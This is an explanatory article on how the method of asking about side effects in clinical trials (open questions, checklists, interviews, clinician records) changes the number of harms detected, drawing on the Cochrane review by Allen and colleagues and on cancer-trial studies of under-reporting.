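# Active and passive detection of drug side effects, and how the method changes the count of harms

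## What does it mean to look for side effects actively or passively?

A side effect is an unwanted effect of a drug at the dose that doctors normally prescribe. Researchers look for side effects in clinical trials, in which some patients take the drug, others take a placebo (a dummy pill), and staff record health problems in both groups. Blood tests and physical examinations detect some of these problems, but many others, such as nausea, low mood or a loss of interest in sex, come to light only if patients mention them. Staff can wait for patients to do so, perhaps after a general "How have you been?", or they can ask every patient about a list of named symptoms. Trialists call the procedure for finding out whether an event has occurred "ascertainment". It is passive when staff wait or ask only in general terms, and active when they check every participant for named events in the same way.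 Patients report more symptoms when staff name them, sometimes several times more, so the side-effect rate in a journal article depends partly on how staff asked.

### From symptom to results table

Suppose a woman in an eight-week antidepressant trial finds in the third week that she can no longer reach orgasm. Many steps must follow before her problem is counted in the published results.

She has to notice it as a change in her health. Depression itself dulls sexual interest, and if she has been ill for a year she may have no clear idea of what is normal for her. At the next clinic visit, possibly two weeks later, she has to remember it while a nurse takes her blood pressure and asks about her sleep. She has to decide whether it is the sort of thing the nurse means, whether it is related to the tablets, and whether it is bad enough to mention. Then she has to tell someone she has met twice,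 which many patients never do.

Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, describe answering such questions in similar terms, as comprehension, judgement, recall and communication. They borrow the scheme from general research on questionnaires and concede that little is known about how it works for side effects. An earlier study of theirs suggested that a question's detail and wording affect whether people recognise something as a health problem. If that is right, the question affects a patient's answer before she starts to speak. A nurse who mentions "difficulty reaching orgasm" helps the woman notice and remember the problem, and also shows her that she can talk about it.

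After that, the clinician decides what to record. The clinician may attribute the problem to the depression and leave it out, or may write "sexual problem" where a colleague at another hospital would write "anorgasmia". Data staff then match these words to terms in a standard medical dictionary and count the patients under each term. If the two descriptions are matched to different terms, one common complaint is counted as two less common ones.

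That can keep it out of the published results, because many results tables include only events above a certain frequency. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where many trials must post their results. Under NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), trialists have to list a non-serious event only if more than 5 percent of the patients in some group had it. Journal articles can be far more selective. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) examined a trial of quetiapine, an antipsychotic, in people with bipolar depression. The full clinical study report, the kind of document that a manufacturer prepares for regulators, listed 316 different kinds of event. Including only those that affected at least 1 percent of patients in any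 group would have left 126. The public accounts of the trial that stated their rule included only events that affected at least 10 percent of the patients on quetiapine and were at least twice as frequent as on placebo, which left five. However thoroughly trialists question patients, readers of the published results will not see the events left out at this stage.

### Events, reactions and the placebo group

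The clinician records an adverse event, which is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a person taking a drug, such as a broken ankle or a cold, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse drug reaction is an adverse event that the drug is reasonably suspected of causing. The *E2D Guideline* from ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, requires "at least a reasonable possibility" of a causal link. It makes an exception for drugs already on the market, where an event that someone reports spontaneously counts as a reaction for regulatory purposes even if the person says nothing about the cause.

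Patients and their doctors care about reactions, but trials collect events because nobody can reliably tell the two apart in an individual patient. The woman's difficulty could come from the antidepressant, the depression, her marriage or all three. Trial doctors do judge whether the drug caused a particular event, and NIH considered including these judgements in the registry. It decided not to, reasoning that they can be subjective and misleading, and that anyone can compare the rates in the two groups once a trial is over.

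The comparison works because of randomisation. If chance alone decides who gets the drug, then in a large enough trial the two groups will be alike in age, illness and everything else, including things that nobody thought to measure. Dworkin, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* that this allows researchers to conclude that the drug caused a difference in outcome. Suppose that 30 of 200 patients on a drug report headaches, and 20 of 200 on placebo. The risk difference is the event rate on the drug minus the rate on placebo, here 15 percent minus 10 percent, or 5 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, here 1.5. On these figures the drug probably accounts for about ten of the thirty headaches, although we can't tell which ones.

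The comparison can also be distorted if patients or staff know who is taking what. A woman who knows that she is on the real drug may watch herself more closely, and a nurse who knows it may question her more thoroughly. Expecting harm can also produce symptoms that the drug's chemistry does not cause, which is called the nocebo effect. Blinding, which means concealing who gets the drug, should spread such symptoms evenly over both groups so that they cancel out when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. Dworkin and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 2,000 trials in which estimates of treatment effects were on average 13 percent larger where blinding was absent or inadequate, with more bias in subjective outcomes such as pain and mood than in objective ones. Most side effects that patients have to report are subjective. Blinding can also fail, since patients can sometimes tell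 from a characteristic side effect which pill they have.

### Ways of asking, from least effort to most

In the most passive approach, trial staff don't ask patients about side effects. They start by telling patients something like "Ring the clinic if anything troubles you", and write down whatever is reported. An event that a patient mentions without being asked is a spontaneous report in the strict sense. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, describes a version of this approach in its handbook, in which participants and researchers can report any event at any time during the study. One strength of this approach is that it can pick up harms nobody foresaw, whereas a list of symptoms can include only those its compilers thought of.

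An open question is a general enquiry that names no symptom. Allen and colleagues give "How have you been feeling?" as an example; Mayo-Wilson and colleagues give "Have you noticed any symptoms since your last examination?" Asking one takes a few seconds and gives the patient a chance to speak. But it doesn't tell her what the staff want to know, and she still has to notice, recall and judge her symptoms herself.

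With a checklist, staff ask the patient whether she has had each of a series of named symptoms: "Have you had a headache, stomach ache, or sore muscles?" She only has to recognize the symptoms on the list, rather than recall them unprompted. This helps the woman in the antidepressant trial only if the list includes a question such as "Have you had difficulty reaching orgasm?" A forty-item checklist with nothing about sex may help her no more than the open question did. Trialists cannot include every possible symptom, because patients tire of very long lists.

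A rating scale adds degree. A typical item might read "Over the past week, how strong has your interest in sex been?", with five or six answers from very strong to none at all. If staff also use the scale before the first dose, they can tell a new problem from one that the patient brought with her, which matters a great deal in an illness that affects sex by itself. The price is a string of further decisions about what to count. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues list five things that trialists must fix for a harm that they measure in this way:

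- the domain, such as sexual function
- the particular instrument
- the metric, for instance change since the start of the trial
- how to combine the patients' results, as an average or as the share of patients past some cut-off
- the time point

Two teams can use the same scale, disagree on the cut-off, and publish different rates.

The in-depth interview takes the most effort. A trained interviewer might begin with "Has anything changed in your relationship since you started the tablets?" and then, depending on the answer, ask "When did that begin?" and "How much does it bother you?" Interviews are slow and expensive, and there is little research on them. Allen and colleagues found 33 studies comparing methods, of which two included interviews.

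Trials can detect some harms without asking patients anything. Blood tests can reveal strain on the liver in a patient who feels well, and an examination can reveal high blood pressure. This is also active ascertainment, and it makes up much of what trials actively check. In *Reporting of Methods Used to Ascertain Adverse Events of Special Interest (AESI)*, Hong, Rowhani-Farid and colleagues reviewed documents from 64 pivotal trials of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018 and 2019. They looked at 322 events that the companies or investigators had singled out for attention, often in advance. The trials had checked 71 percent of these systematically and 9 percent non-systematically. For the other 19 percent, Hong and colleagues could not determine the method even from the underlying documents. Most of the systematically checked events were laboratory abnormalities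 rather than direct measures of how patients were doing. So a trial team can measure every participant's liver enzymes on a fixed schedule and accurately call its safety monitoring systematic without ever asking about sexual problems.

### Systematic and non-systematic assessment in the US registry

ClinicalTrials.gov requires trialists to label their collection of adverse events as systematic or non-systematic. NIH's rule, which took effect in January 2017, defines systematic assessment as using "a specific method of ascertaining the presence of an adverse event", such as checklists, questionnaires or laboratory tests at regular intervals. Non-systematic assessment relies on spontaneous reporting, such as participants coming forward unprompted. The two labels correspond closely to active and passive ascertainment, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies used the terms "proactively"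 and "passively" collected events.

An open question that staff ask every patient at every visit is hard to classify, because it is general but asked on a schedule. One commenter on the draft rule asked whether it would count as systematic. NIH answered that a routine general question is non-systematic however regularly staff ask it, but that more specific questions asked at regular intervals can count as systematic. This seems the right place to draw the line, because an open question leaves it largely to the patient to think of what to report. The labels are still coarse, since a three-item checklist and an hour-long interview can both count as systematic. Another commenter wanted a free-text description instead of the two-way choice, but NIH kept the choice for consistency, with an optional text field beside it.

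The word "spontaneous" is more confusing than either label, because authors use it for different things. In Cochrane's handbook, it covers events that people report of their own accord. Hong and colleagues, in their study of the 64 trials, use "spontaneous responses" for answers to non-targeted questions, so a patient who answers "How have you been feeling?" has responded spontaneously. Many older papers do the same. For drugs already on the market, the current international guideline separates spontaneous reports from solicited ones, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. An article that gives a rate of "spontaneously reported" sexual problems may therefore describe patients whom nobody asked, or patients who were asked an open question every fortnight, and readers can only tell which from its methods section.

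### Why two honest trials can disagree

Any method of detecting an adverse event can miss people who had the event or record it in people who did not. The method's sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom it records as having it. Its specificity is the share of people without the event whom it records as not having it.

An invented example shows how much the method of asking can change a result. Suppose two teams study the same drug in similar patients, 40 of every 100 of whom develop a sexual problem, and each team accurately reports the answers it gets. One team asks an open question, which identifies one in five affected patients and produces no false reports, so it reports a rate of 8 percent. The other uses a checklist, which identifies nine in ten affected patients, or 36, but also leads 3 of the 60 unaffected patients to say yes by mistake, so it reports a rate of 39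 percent.

Real trials also differ in other ways, such as how long they follow patients and which events their reports include. *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately Part 2* (2019) examined 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and seven of quetiapine for bipolar depression, and found that reports on the same drug gave information about different adverse events. Careful readers could allow for some of these differences if reports always described how harms were collected. CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reporting trials, includes an item on how harms were defined and assessed, with "systematically, non-systematically" as its examples. Reporting before then was poor. In *Characterizing Adverse Event Methods Reported in ClinicalTrials.gov and Publications*, Hong, Basista and Tse examined 40 trials that had both a registry entry with results and a journal article, and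 found the collection approach described in both places for four of them. A reader who sees the 8 percent in one article and the 39 percent in another may well conclude that the two trials studied different kinds of patient, or that one team was careless.

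## How much does the way of asking change the number of side effects found?

Nearly every study that has compared the two methods found more side effects with a checklist than with an open question, but the size of the difference varies widely. The checklist raised the share of people reporting any complaint from 80 to 93 percent in a study of pharmacy staff and students, and from 14 to 77 percent in a trial of men with prostate trouble. Much of this variation comes from the exact wording of the questions and from whether researchers count people, complaints or cases of a single symptom.

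### An experiment with three forms

The clearest evidence comes from a trial of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy, in men with enlarged prostates. All the men took a placebo for a month before the trial proper began. At the end of that month, Bent, Padula and Avins (2006) compared three ways of asking about side effects, in *Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events*. A computer randomly assigned 214 of the men to fill in one of three forms themselves. The first form asked, "Did you have any significant medical problem since the last study visit?" The second asked whether a medical problem had limited the man's usual activities for more than a day. The third listed 53 symptoms, grouped by region of the body, and asked which ones he had experienced.

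The Cochrane review by Allen and colleagues includes the experiment's results. The 70 men who answered the question about significant problems reported 11 events, the 70 who answered the question about limited activities reported 14, and the 74 who completed the checklist reported 238. Ten men (14 percent) in the first group reported at least one event, compared with nine (13 percent) in the second and 57 (77 percent) in the third. The 11 and 14 are numbers of events, but they are easy to misquote as percentages because the real percentages are so close.

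The computer assigned the forms at random, so the forms must account for nearly all of a gap this large. The drug did not contribute to it, because every man was taking a placebo.

The wording of the two open questions probably widened the gap, though. One asked about "significant" problems and the other about days of restricted activity. A man who had had a blocked nose and a couple of headaches could truthfully answer no to both and still tick two boxes on the checklist. If a nurse had asked him "How have you been feeling?", he might well have mentioned the headaches. The experiment therefore combined the effect of naming symptoms with the effect of asking about trivial ones, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

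### Thirty-three studies and a puzzling range

Most of the other evidence is in the same Cochrane review. Allen and colleagues screened 9,663 records, published up to March 2015, for studies comparing ways of asking about side effects. The 33 that qualified date back to 1967 and cover treatments for high blood pressure, depression, migraine, gonorrhoea and many other conditions. Twenty-five of them questioned the same patients by two or more methods, and the other eight used different methods for different groups, as in the saw palmetto experiment.

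Allen and colleagues could not combine the results into an average. Some studies counted events, some counted patients, and others gave only a mean per patient or a score that mixed frequency with severity. Only a handful of the 26 comparisons made within drug trials had clearly excluded symptoms that patients had before treatment. The reviewers therefore described the studies in words, and concluded that more specific questions produce more reports, often substantially more.

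The review's abstract gives one range of risk ratios for open questions compared with checklists, from 0.12 to 0.64. Cochrane's online summary of the review, *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health*, repeats this range. If 100 patients in a trial would report a problem on a checklist, a ratio of 0.12 means that only 12 would report one when asked an open question, and the trial would miss the other 88. At 0.64, it would miss 36.

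But the label looks like a mistake. For the studies with separate groups, the review also lists the difference between the shares of people who reported something by each method. These differences range from 0.12 to 0.64, or 12 to 64 percentage points, for open questions compared with checklists. Dividing the shares instead gives ratios from 0.17 to 0.87.

The figures come from the study by Bent, Padula and Avins and three earlier ones. Ciccolunghi and Chaudri (1975) sent employees of a Swiss research company forms with three blank lines, ten blank lines or 38 listed symptoms. Borghi and colleagues (1984) gave Italian patients with high blood pressure either a blank card or a list of 49 items. Spilker and Kessler (1987) gave American pharmacy staff and students a form with either blank spaces or 25 symptoms. The table shows how many people in each study reported at least one complaint, with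 differences and ratios calculated before rounding.

| Comparison | Open question or blank form | Checklist | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent, "significant" problem | 14% | 77% | 63 | 0.19 |
| Bent, limited activities | 13% | 77% | 64 | 0.17 |
| Ciccolunghi, three blank lines | 41% | 89% | 48 | 0.46 |
| Ciccolunghi, ten blank lines | 36% | 89% | 53 | 0.40 |
| Borghi, patients on a beta-blocker | 45% | 65% | 20 | 0.70 |
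| Borghi, patients on a diuretic | 57% | 69% | 13 | 0.82 |
| Spilker | 80% | 93% | 12 | 0.87 |

The mislabelling reverses the order of the results. The 0.12 comes from Spilker and Kessler, whose blank form found about 87 people with a complaint for every 100 that the checklist found. Someone who takes 0.12 for a ratio will think that the blank form found only 12. The 0.64 comes from the saw palmetto experiment, which had the widest gap, but read as a ratio it would be the smallest gap in the range.

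### People, complaints and single symptoms

Even the corrected ratios can mislead, because they count people with at least one complaint rather than complaints. When 80 percent of people already report something on a blank form, a checklist can't raise that figure by more than a quarter, however many more symptoms it finds. Spilker and Kessler's blank form produced 1.7 symptoms per person and their checklist 3.5, so the number of complaints doubled while the number of people complaining barely changed. In the saw palmetto experiment, the share of men with a complaint was more than five times as high with the checklist as with the question about significant problems, and the number of complaints per man was about twenty times as high.

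A checklist can split one bad night into separate complaints of insomnia, tiredness and poor concentration, which a patient asked an open question might describe in a single sentence. Trials also differ in how they count repeated reports. In a trial of a digital treatment described in *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting* (2025), an event that the same patient reported several times was counted once.

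The largest study in the review, by Rosenthal and colleagues (1996), covered 5,559 German patients with high blood pressure. About 13 percent mentioned a relevant complaint when a physician asked about their general state, and 50 percent ticked one on a questionnaire afterwards. The number of complaints also rose, from 984 to 7,055. Some of the gap is artificial, because the researchers counted what patients told the physician only if it matched an item on the questionnaire.

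The gap was even wider among 203 French patients with Parkinson's disease, whom Perez-Lloret and colleagues (2012) questioned about the previous week. When asked whether they had noticed any unpleasant effects of their medicines, 42 percent named at least one. When staff then went through a list of possible adverse events, every patient reported something, and the total rose from 113 events to 1,573. The open question asked patients to report only what they blamed on their medicines, while the list could pick up any symptom that a person with Parkinson's disease might have. The 100 percent rate therefore probably reflects many symptoms of the disease as well as side effects.

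The rate of a particular symptom is usually the most useful figure for a doctor choosing between drugs, and the way of asking can affect it more than the table suggests. Os and colleagues (1994) followed 828 Norwegian patients on one of two blood-pressure drugs, one of which is known to cause a cough. Six percent mentioned a cough unprompted, and 22 percent reported one when asked directly. Landén and colleagues (2005) found sexual side effects of antidepressants in 6 percent of patients with an open question and 41 percent with direct questions, a ratio of about 0.14. So losses as large as the abstract seems to describe do happen, at least for a single, embarrassing symptom.

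The gap can also appear within minutes. Barrowman and colleagues (1970) gave 24 healthy medical students either pentagastrin, a drug that stimulates the stomach, or salt water. Over the next nine minutes, an observer asked them three times to describe any unusual sensation, and they described 31. At ten minutes, the observer asked about particular symptoms, and they reported 57. The students' only task was to notice what they felt, and they had little time to forget anything.

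### What makes a list find more

A trial team using a checklist has to choose what goes on it, and the obvious choice is the drug's known side effects. In *Comparison of increasingly detailed elicitation methods* (2004), Greenhill, Vitiello and colleagues tested how well that works with 59 American children who had recently started psychiatric medication. Clinicians, nearly all of them psychiatrists, interviewed the families using a three-part script.

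The script began with three general questions about whether the child had had any health problems, had done less because of feeling unwell, or had complained of aches or of a body that "feels funny". The answers revealed 48 adverse events. The clinicians then asked 18 questions about clinically important side effects of various psychiatric drugs, which added 16 events, and 24 questions covering each body system in turn, which added 129. Without the body-system questions, the interview would have recorded about a third of the 193 events.

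Each event was counted only under the part of the interview where it first came up, so the body-system review, which came last, might have accounted for even more events if it had come first. The review probably found more because it covered a broader range of symptoms. It had only six more questions than the drug-specific part, too few to explain the difference. Many of the 129 events it found may have been ordinary childhood complaints, and the clinicians considered only 15 percent of them clinically relevant, compared with 31 percent of those from the general questions. Even so, the review found about half of all the relevant events.

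Of the clinicians who carried out the body-system review, 70 percent found it too detailed and 74 percent thought it took too long. Eighty percent of the parents called it "just right", although those who were paid to take part were noticeably happier with it than those who were not.

Other changes to the questions made little difference. The employees in Ciccolunghi and Chaudri's study wrote down no more symptoms when they had ten blank lines than when they had three. The two open questions in the saw palmetto experiment performed equally badly. Patients given a Dutch team's long checklist reported similar numbers of events with or without headings for parts of the body. If headings don't matter, the questions about each body system in Greenhill's study presumably helped because of their content, not because they were organized by body system.

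A short list adds less. In a Swedish study of 515 patients on an antibiotic for gonorrhoea, a general question about "troubles from the drug" identified 25 reactions, and a list naming little more than stomach trouble and rashes added 16. The number added also depends on how many symptoms participants have to report. In an earlier study, Allen and colleagues used similar checklists at two African sites. In Tanzania, where the participants were outpatients with symptoms of malaria, the checklist added 20 events to the 23 found by open questions. In South Africa, where they were HIV-positive but otherwise healthy volunteers, it added one event to the six found by open questions.

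### Two exceptions

Of the 19 comparisons in which the same patients answered both an open question and a checklist, two failed to show the usual result.

*At equipotent doses, isradipine is better tolerated than amlodipine* (Hermans, Deblander and colleagues, 1994) reports a Belgian trial of two related blood-pressure drugs in 205 patients. Staff asked the patients "How have you felt since your last visit?" and then gave them a questionnaire on known side effects of this class of drugs. Before treatment, 10 percent of patients reported an adverse event in answer to the open question and 19 percent did on the questionnaire. After six weeks on the drugs, the figures were 26 and 31 percent. The questionnaire still found about twice as many events as the open question, but the number of patients reporting at least one was no longer clearly larger.

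The questionnaire named only six symptoms: swollen ankles, headache, flushing, palpitations, dizziness and nausea. The open question could bring up any symptom, so a patient with backache could count as affected under the open question but not under the questionnaire. Huskisson and Wojtulewski (1974) had seen the same trade-off in patients with arthritis. Those who went through a list of 21 possible side effects reported the listed ones more often, and unlisted ones less often, than patients who got only an open question.

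The Belgian result is also weaker than it sounds. The figure still rose from 26 to 31 percent of patients, and the review's confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 14. Allen and colleagues calculated this interval with a method meant for two separate groups, although the same people had answered both times. This mismatch makes a real difference harder to detect.

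The other exception is a Dutch study, *The validity of a patient-reported adverse drug event questionnaire* (de Vries, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2014), which compared a checklist with an unusually demanding open question. Seventy-eight people taking tablets for diabetes kept a paper diary for three months, writing down each day any symptoms they had and whether they thought a drug was responsible. They then filled in an online checklist. Half of them, chosen at random, reported on the past three months and the other half on the past four weeks.

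The people with the three-month checklist had recorded 70 suspected side effects in their diaries, and the checklist picked up 29 of these, or 41 percent. The researchers also grouped the events by body system, counting each system once per patient. By this measure the open method found more, with 55 events in the diaries and 35 in the three-month checklist. Over four weeks the checklist found more, with 21 events compared with six in the diaries, and only two matched.

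Forgetting can explain the three-month result. Patients had about ninety chances to record a symptom in their diaries while it was fresh, but only one chance to recall it on the checklist, possibly months later. The four-week result may be partly due to forward telescoping, in which people remember an old event as more recent than it was. When de Vries and colleagues compared the four-week answers with the full three months of diaries, they found five further matches, which suggests that some patients had reported older symptoms as occurring in the last four weeks. Patients could also change their minds about the cause. Someone who had blamed a week of dizziness on a virus might start to suspect the tablets after seeing "dizziness" in a list of possible drug effects.

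The study doesn't really contradict the others, because it shows that asking often can make up for asking vaguely. It leaves open whether a daily checklist would have done better than both methods. Only six patients recorded anything in the last four weeks of the diaries, so the four-week figures could easily have been different. A daily diary is also a lot to ask of people, and 35 of the 113 who had agreed to take part did not complete the study.

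### How sound the comparisons are

Most of the studies in the review questioned the same patients twice, usually with the open question first. This design needs fewer patients, but the first method can affect the results of the second. A patient who has just thought about her health to answer an open question is better prepared for the checklist. Allen and colleagues call this priming, and it would tend to inflate the number of side effects the checklist finds.

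Patients may also hold back at the start if they know that a checklist is coming. In psychiatric trials studied by Jacobson and colleagues (1987), patients seem to have reported 1.6 times as many events per assessment in answer to general questions when staff asked only those questions as when the same questions opened a longer interview. If patients do hold back, some of the events that a checklist appears to add in these studies are ones they would have volunteered without it.

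Studies with separate groups avoid both problems, and they too found more with a checklist, so priming can't be the whole explanation. But there are only eight such studies, and they have weaknesses of their own. At least three did not allocate people to the methods at random. Ciccolunghi and Chaudri sent their forms through the internal post and got only about half of them back, and people with nothing to report may have been less likely to return a long form. Their participants, like Spilker and Kessler's, were not trial patients. The saw palmetto experiment has the best design of the eight, but its two open questions set a very high threshold for reporting a problem.

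The studies used almost no blinding. Patients know which question they have been asked, but the staff usually knew too, and a nurse holding a 50-item list may hurry through "How have you been?" Only Borghi and colleagues stated that the investigator did not see the patients' forms. Bent, Padula and Avins blinded their analysts to which form each man had filled in, but not the study assistants, who recorded some of the answers.

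None of the 33 studies had an independent record of what patients had really experienced, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity or specificity of either method. The gap between an open question and a checklist could consist of real symptoms that the open question missed, mistaken answers that the checklist prompted, or both. The diary that de Vries and colleagues called a gold standard doesn't solve this, because a diary with an open question also misses whatever patients don't think of as a symptom.

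Finally, the published studies may not be typical. Allen and colleagues point out that researchers who found no difference between two methods might not have reported it. The reviewers read only reports in English, and they found 14 of their 33 studies through reference lists and other hand searches after the databases had missed them, so there are probably more that nobody has found. Unpublished null results would shrink the typical gap, but they are very unlikely to eliminate it, because the differences are large and consistent across varied patients and drugs. The direction of the effect is about as well established as anything in this field, but no single multiplier will convert the rate found with an open question into the rate a checklist would have found.

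### Newer work

Publications since the review's 2015 search deal more with how researchers ask, or should ask, than with the size of the gap. In *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data* (2017), a panel of experts on malaria trials rated possible questions over several rounds. They agreed that the best opening question asks explicitly about change, such as whether the patient has noticed any new complaint since the last visit. They advised against asking about "side effects from the drug", because that requires the patient to judge the cause. By that standard, the open questions in the Parkinson's and gonorrhoea studies were poor, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

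The panel endorsed 39 of 44 specific symptoms for use in structured questioning, but agreed on only three of 11 questions about body parts, systems or functions. This seems at odds with Greenhill's results, in which the body-system review found more than everything else combined. However, the panel only gave its opinion of the questions and did not count how many side effects each one would find.

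Electronic forms have made frequent questioning easier, and they make active and passive methods harder to tell apart. In the 2025 trial of a digital treatment, patients could report problems through two online questionnaires, by email or by telephone. When staff question everyone on a schedule, how often they ask can affect the count. *Developing a process for assessing the safety* (2024) describes the plan for a trial of STOP, a digital mental health treatment, in which researchers go through a checklist with most participants every fortnight and with those at higher risk every week. The trial team expects the weekly checks to produce more reports and plans extra analyses to see how much this affects the results.

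*Development and feasibility testing of the taVNS adverse events questionnaire* (2026) reviewed studies of a treatment that stimulates a nerve through the skin of the ear. It identified the method of detecting adverse events in 61 of 71 studies. Of the 41 studies that gave people one to five sessions, 26 used structured tools such as questionnaires or symptom scales. The studies that lasted weeks or months mostly used passive methods. Anyone who compares the two sets of studies could therefore find fewer side effects per patient with months of treatment than with a single session, simply because the researchers in the longer studies asked less.

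## Why do patients and doctors leave side effects unreported?

Side effects go unrecorded when patients don't mention them or when doctors hear of them but don't write them down. Researchers have studied side effects that patients don't report mainly by interviewing the patients afterwards. They study doctors' omissions by comparing doctors' records with questionnaires completed by the same patients, and much of that work comes from cancer trials.

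### Patients' reasons

In *How experiences become data*, Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013) asked patients why their answers changed depending on how they were questioned. The patients were in two trials of a malaria drug, artemether-lumefantrine, in places where many people take antiretrovirals, the drugs that control HIV. The 18 South Africans were otherwise healthy HIV-positive volunteers who spent four days on a hospital research ward. The 80 Tanzanians were outpatients at a rural hospital with symptoms of malaria. Staff asked each person a general question about health and medicines, then immediately went through a checklist, and repeated both at a follow-up visit.

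Of the participants who attended both visits, 15 of 16 South Africans and 65 of 76 Tanzanians gave staff different information when the method of questioning changed. The checklist added 20 adverse events in South Africa but only one in Tanzania. The Tanzanians' omissions were mostly in their medical histories, where the checklist added 245 items to the 285 already reported. These omissions also matter, because nausea that a patient had before treatment but first mentions a week later looks like a new event.

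The researchers then interviewed 27 of these people for an hour or two each. Many said they had forgotten, especially minor problems that came and went. Others had judged what was worth reporting. Some South Africans compared their health with the time when AIDS had made them seriously ill, and one reported being "not sick at all" before mentioning a cough and flu. Another participant didn't mention being blind in one eye until asked about it specifically. Tanzanians often named their main complaint and expected the treatment to take care of the rest. Two people revealed a history of sexual dysfunction or poor memory only in the interview. Neither problem was on the checklist, and both people attributed their silence to the problems being untreatable and unrelated to the trial, rather than to embarrassment.

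Some participants also kept quiet out of fear. South Africans worried that staff would drop them from the trial, and three of them separately described other participants who had concealed taking laxatives, missing HIV tablets or having a stomach illness. When the researchers raised this in group discussions, participants denied that it happened. Tanzanians worried about breaking hospital rules, above all the rule against traditional remedies. Several people thought they hardly needed to talk to the doctor, who would learn as much or more from a blood test.

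Allen and colleagues think the two groups understood their role differently. The South Africans showed what the researchers call "trial citizenship": they knew the trial's aims, saw taking part as a kind of job, and watched themselves for side effects. This did not always make them better at reporting, because they compared notes on the ward, and a person whose symptom nobody else shared might conclude that the drug had not caused it. One feared that reporting tiredness after a tablet would give staff "the wrong impression" of the drug. The Tanzanians had come to get well, and tended to rely on the doctor to ask about whatever mattered. A checklist should help people who wait to be asked, but it does little if they expect to be sent home for answering truthfully.

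The two sites differed in so many other ways, including how ill people were, that the study can't show which difference produced which behaviour. Its interviews also covered only people whose answers had changed. But trust seems to matter elsewhere. Allen (2015), in *Optimising methodology for the elicitation of participant-reported data relating to drug safety*, reports that pregnant women in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda shared more once they got on better with antenatal staff.

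Patients in ordinary care also leave some symptoms unreported. Weingart and colleagues (2005), in *Patient-Reported Medication Symptoms in Primary Care*, interviewed 661 patients in Boston and reviewed their medical records. The patients described 286 symptoms that they linked to their medicines, and had discussed 196 of them (69 percent) with their doctors. Researchers judged that 51 drug-related events could have been milder or shorter. In 19 of these cases the patient had not told the doctor about the symptoms, and in 32 the doctor had failed to respond.

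These figures leave out symptoms that patients never connected with a medicine. Older people may be especially likely to miss the connection. Some put their symptoms down to old age and don't want to bother the doctor, according to *Study: Older Adults Often Don't Report Adverse Drug Effects*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

### What doctors write down

In cancer trials, doctors and nurses record side effects with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). It has terms for 837 events, according to *Cancer Clinical Trial Patients' Perceptions of Reporting Adverse Events* (2025), and about a tenth of them are symptoms that a patient could report directly. Clinicians grade each event from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). They draw on what patients tell them, but patients' experiences are "filtered through the interpretations of a clinician" (*Measuring the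 multidimensional aspects of tolerability*, 2025).

In *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment*, Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues (2015) measured how often doctors failed to record symptoms that their patients reported. They used three randomised trials, one in early breast cancer and two in advanced lung cancer, with 1,090 patients at 78 hospitals in Italy and Canada. After each cycle of treatment, doctors filled in a form that listed adverse events by name. Patients answered a quality-of-life questionnaire, rating items such as "Have you felt nauseated?" on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The researchers counted a symptom as missed only if the patient reported it at least once in the first three cycles and the doctor never recorded it at any grade.

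| Symptom | Patients reporting it | Patients for whom doctors recorded it | Missed by doctors, any severity | Missed by doctors, "very much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of appetite | 62% | 19% | 74% | 50% |
| Nausea | 60% | 45% | 41% | 26% |
| Vomiting | 26% | 23% | 47% | 13% |
| Constipation | 51% | 19% | 69% | 44% |
| Diarrhoea | 36% | 23% | 51% | 24% |
| Hair loss | 51% | 19% | 65% | 43% |

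In 51 percent of cases, doctors and patients agreed on whether the patient had lost their appetite, barely more than the 42 percent expected by chance given how often each group reported the symptom. Researchers usually measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For loss of appetite, kappa was (51 − 42) / (100 − 42), or about 0.15. The highest kappa among the six symptoms was 0.45, for diarrhoea.

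Doctors recorded vomiting in almost as many patients as reported it, but often not in the same ones, so comparing only the totals would hide many missed cases. Doctors missed 134 of the 283 patients who reported vomiting, and recorded it in 107 who did not report it. Many of those 107 had probably vomited before the period the questionnaire covered. It covered only the past week, while doctors reported on a whole cycle of three or four weeks, and vomiting is most common in the first days after an infusion. If the questionnaire had covered the full cycle, patients would presumably have reported more vomiting.

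Doctors missed many side effects even with a list of symptoms in front of them. Di Maio and colleagues suggest that some doctors asked only general questions in the consultation and filled in the form afterwards. Patients may also have assumed that the doctor already knew their answers from the questionnaire, or played down side effects because they cared more about the treatment working.

Doctors may also be more likely to miss side effects they don't expect. One of the lung trials compared chemotherapy, which commonly causes nausea, with erlotinib, a tablet that commonly causes diarrhoea. Doctors missed more nausea and vomiting in patients on erlotinib, and more diarrhoea in patients on chemotherapy. If doctors miss side effects equally often in both groups, the recorded rates are too low, but the comparison between the drugs may still be fair. The uneven omissions in this trial would tend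 to exaggerate the differences that doctors already expected.

The researchers had not planned this comparison when the trials began, but a newer and larger one had similar results. In *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity*, Filis, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,566 women who had chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer, in a trial that recruited from 2007 to 2011. Clinicians graded fatigue as less severe than the woman did in 36 to 54 percent of cases, and pain in 23 to 38 percent, depending on the treatment group and the stage of treatment. The gap widened from the middle to the end of treatment for every symptom except nausea and vomiting.

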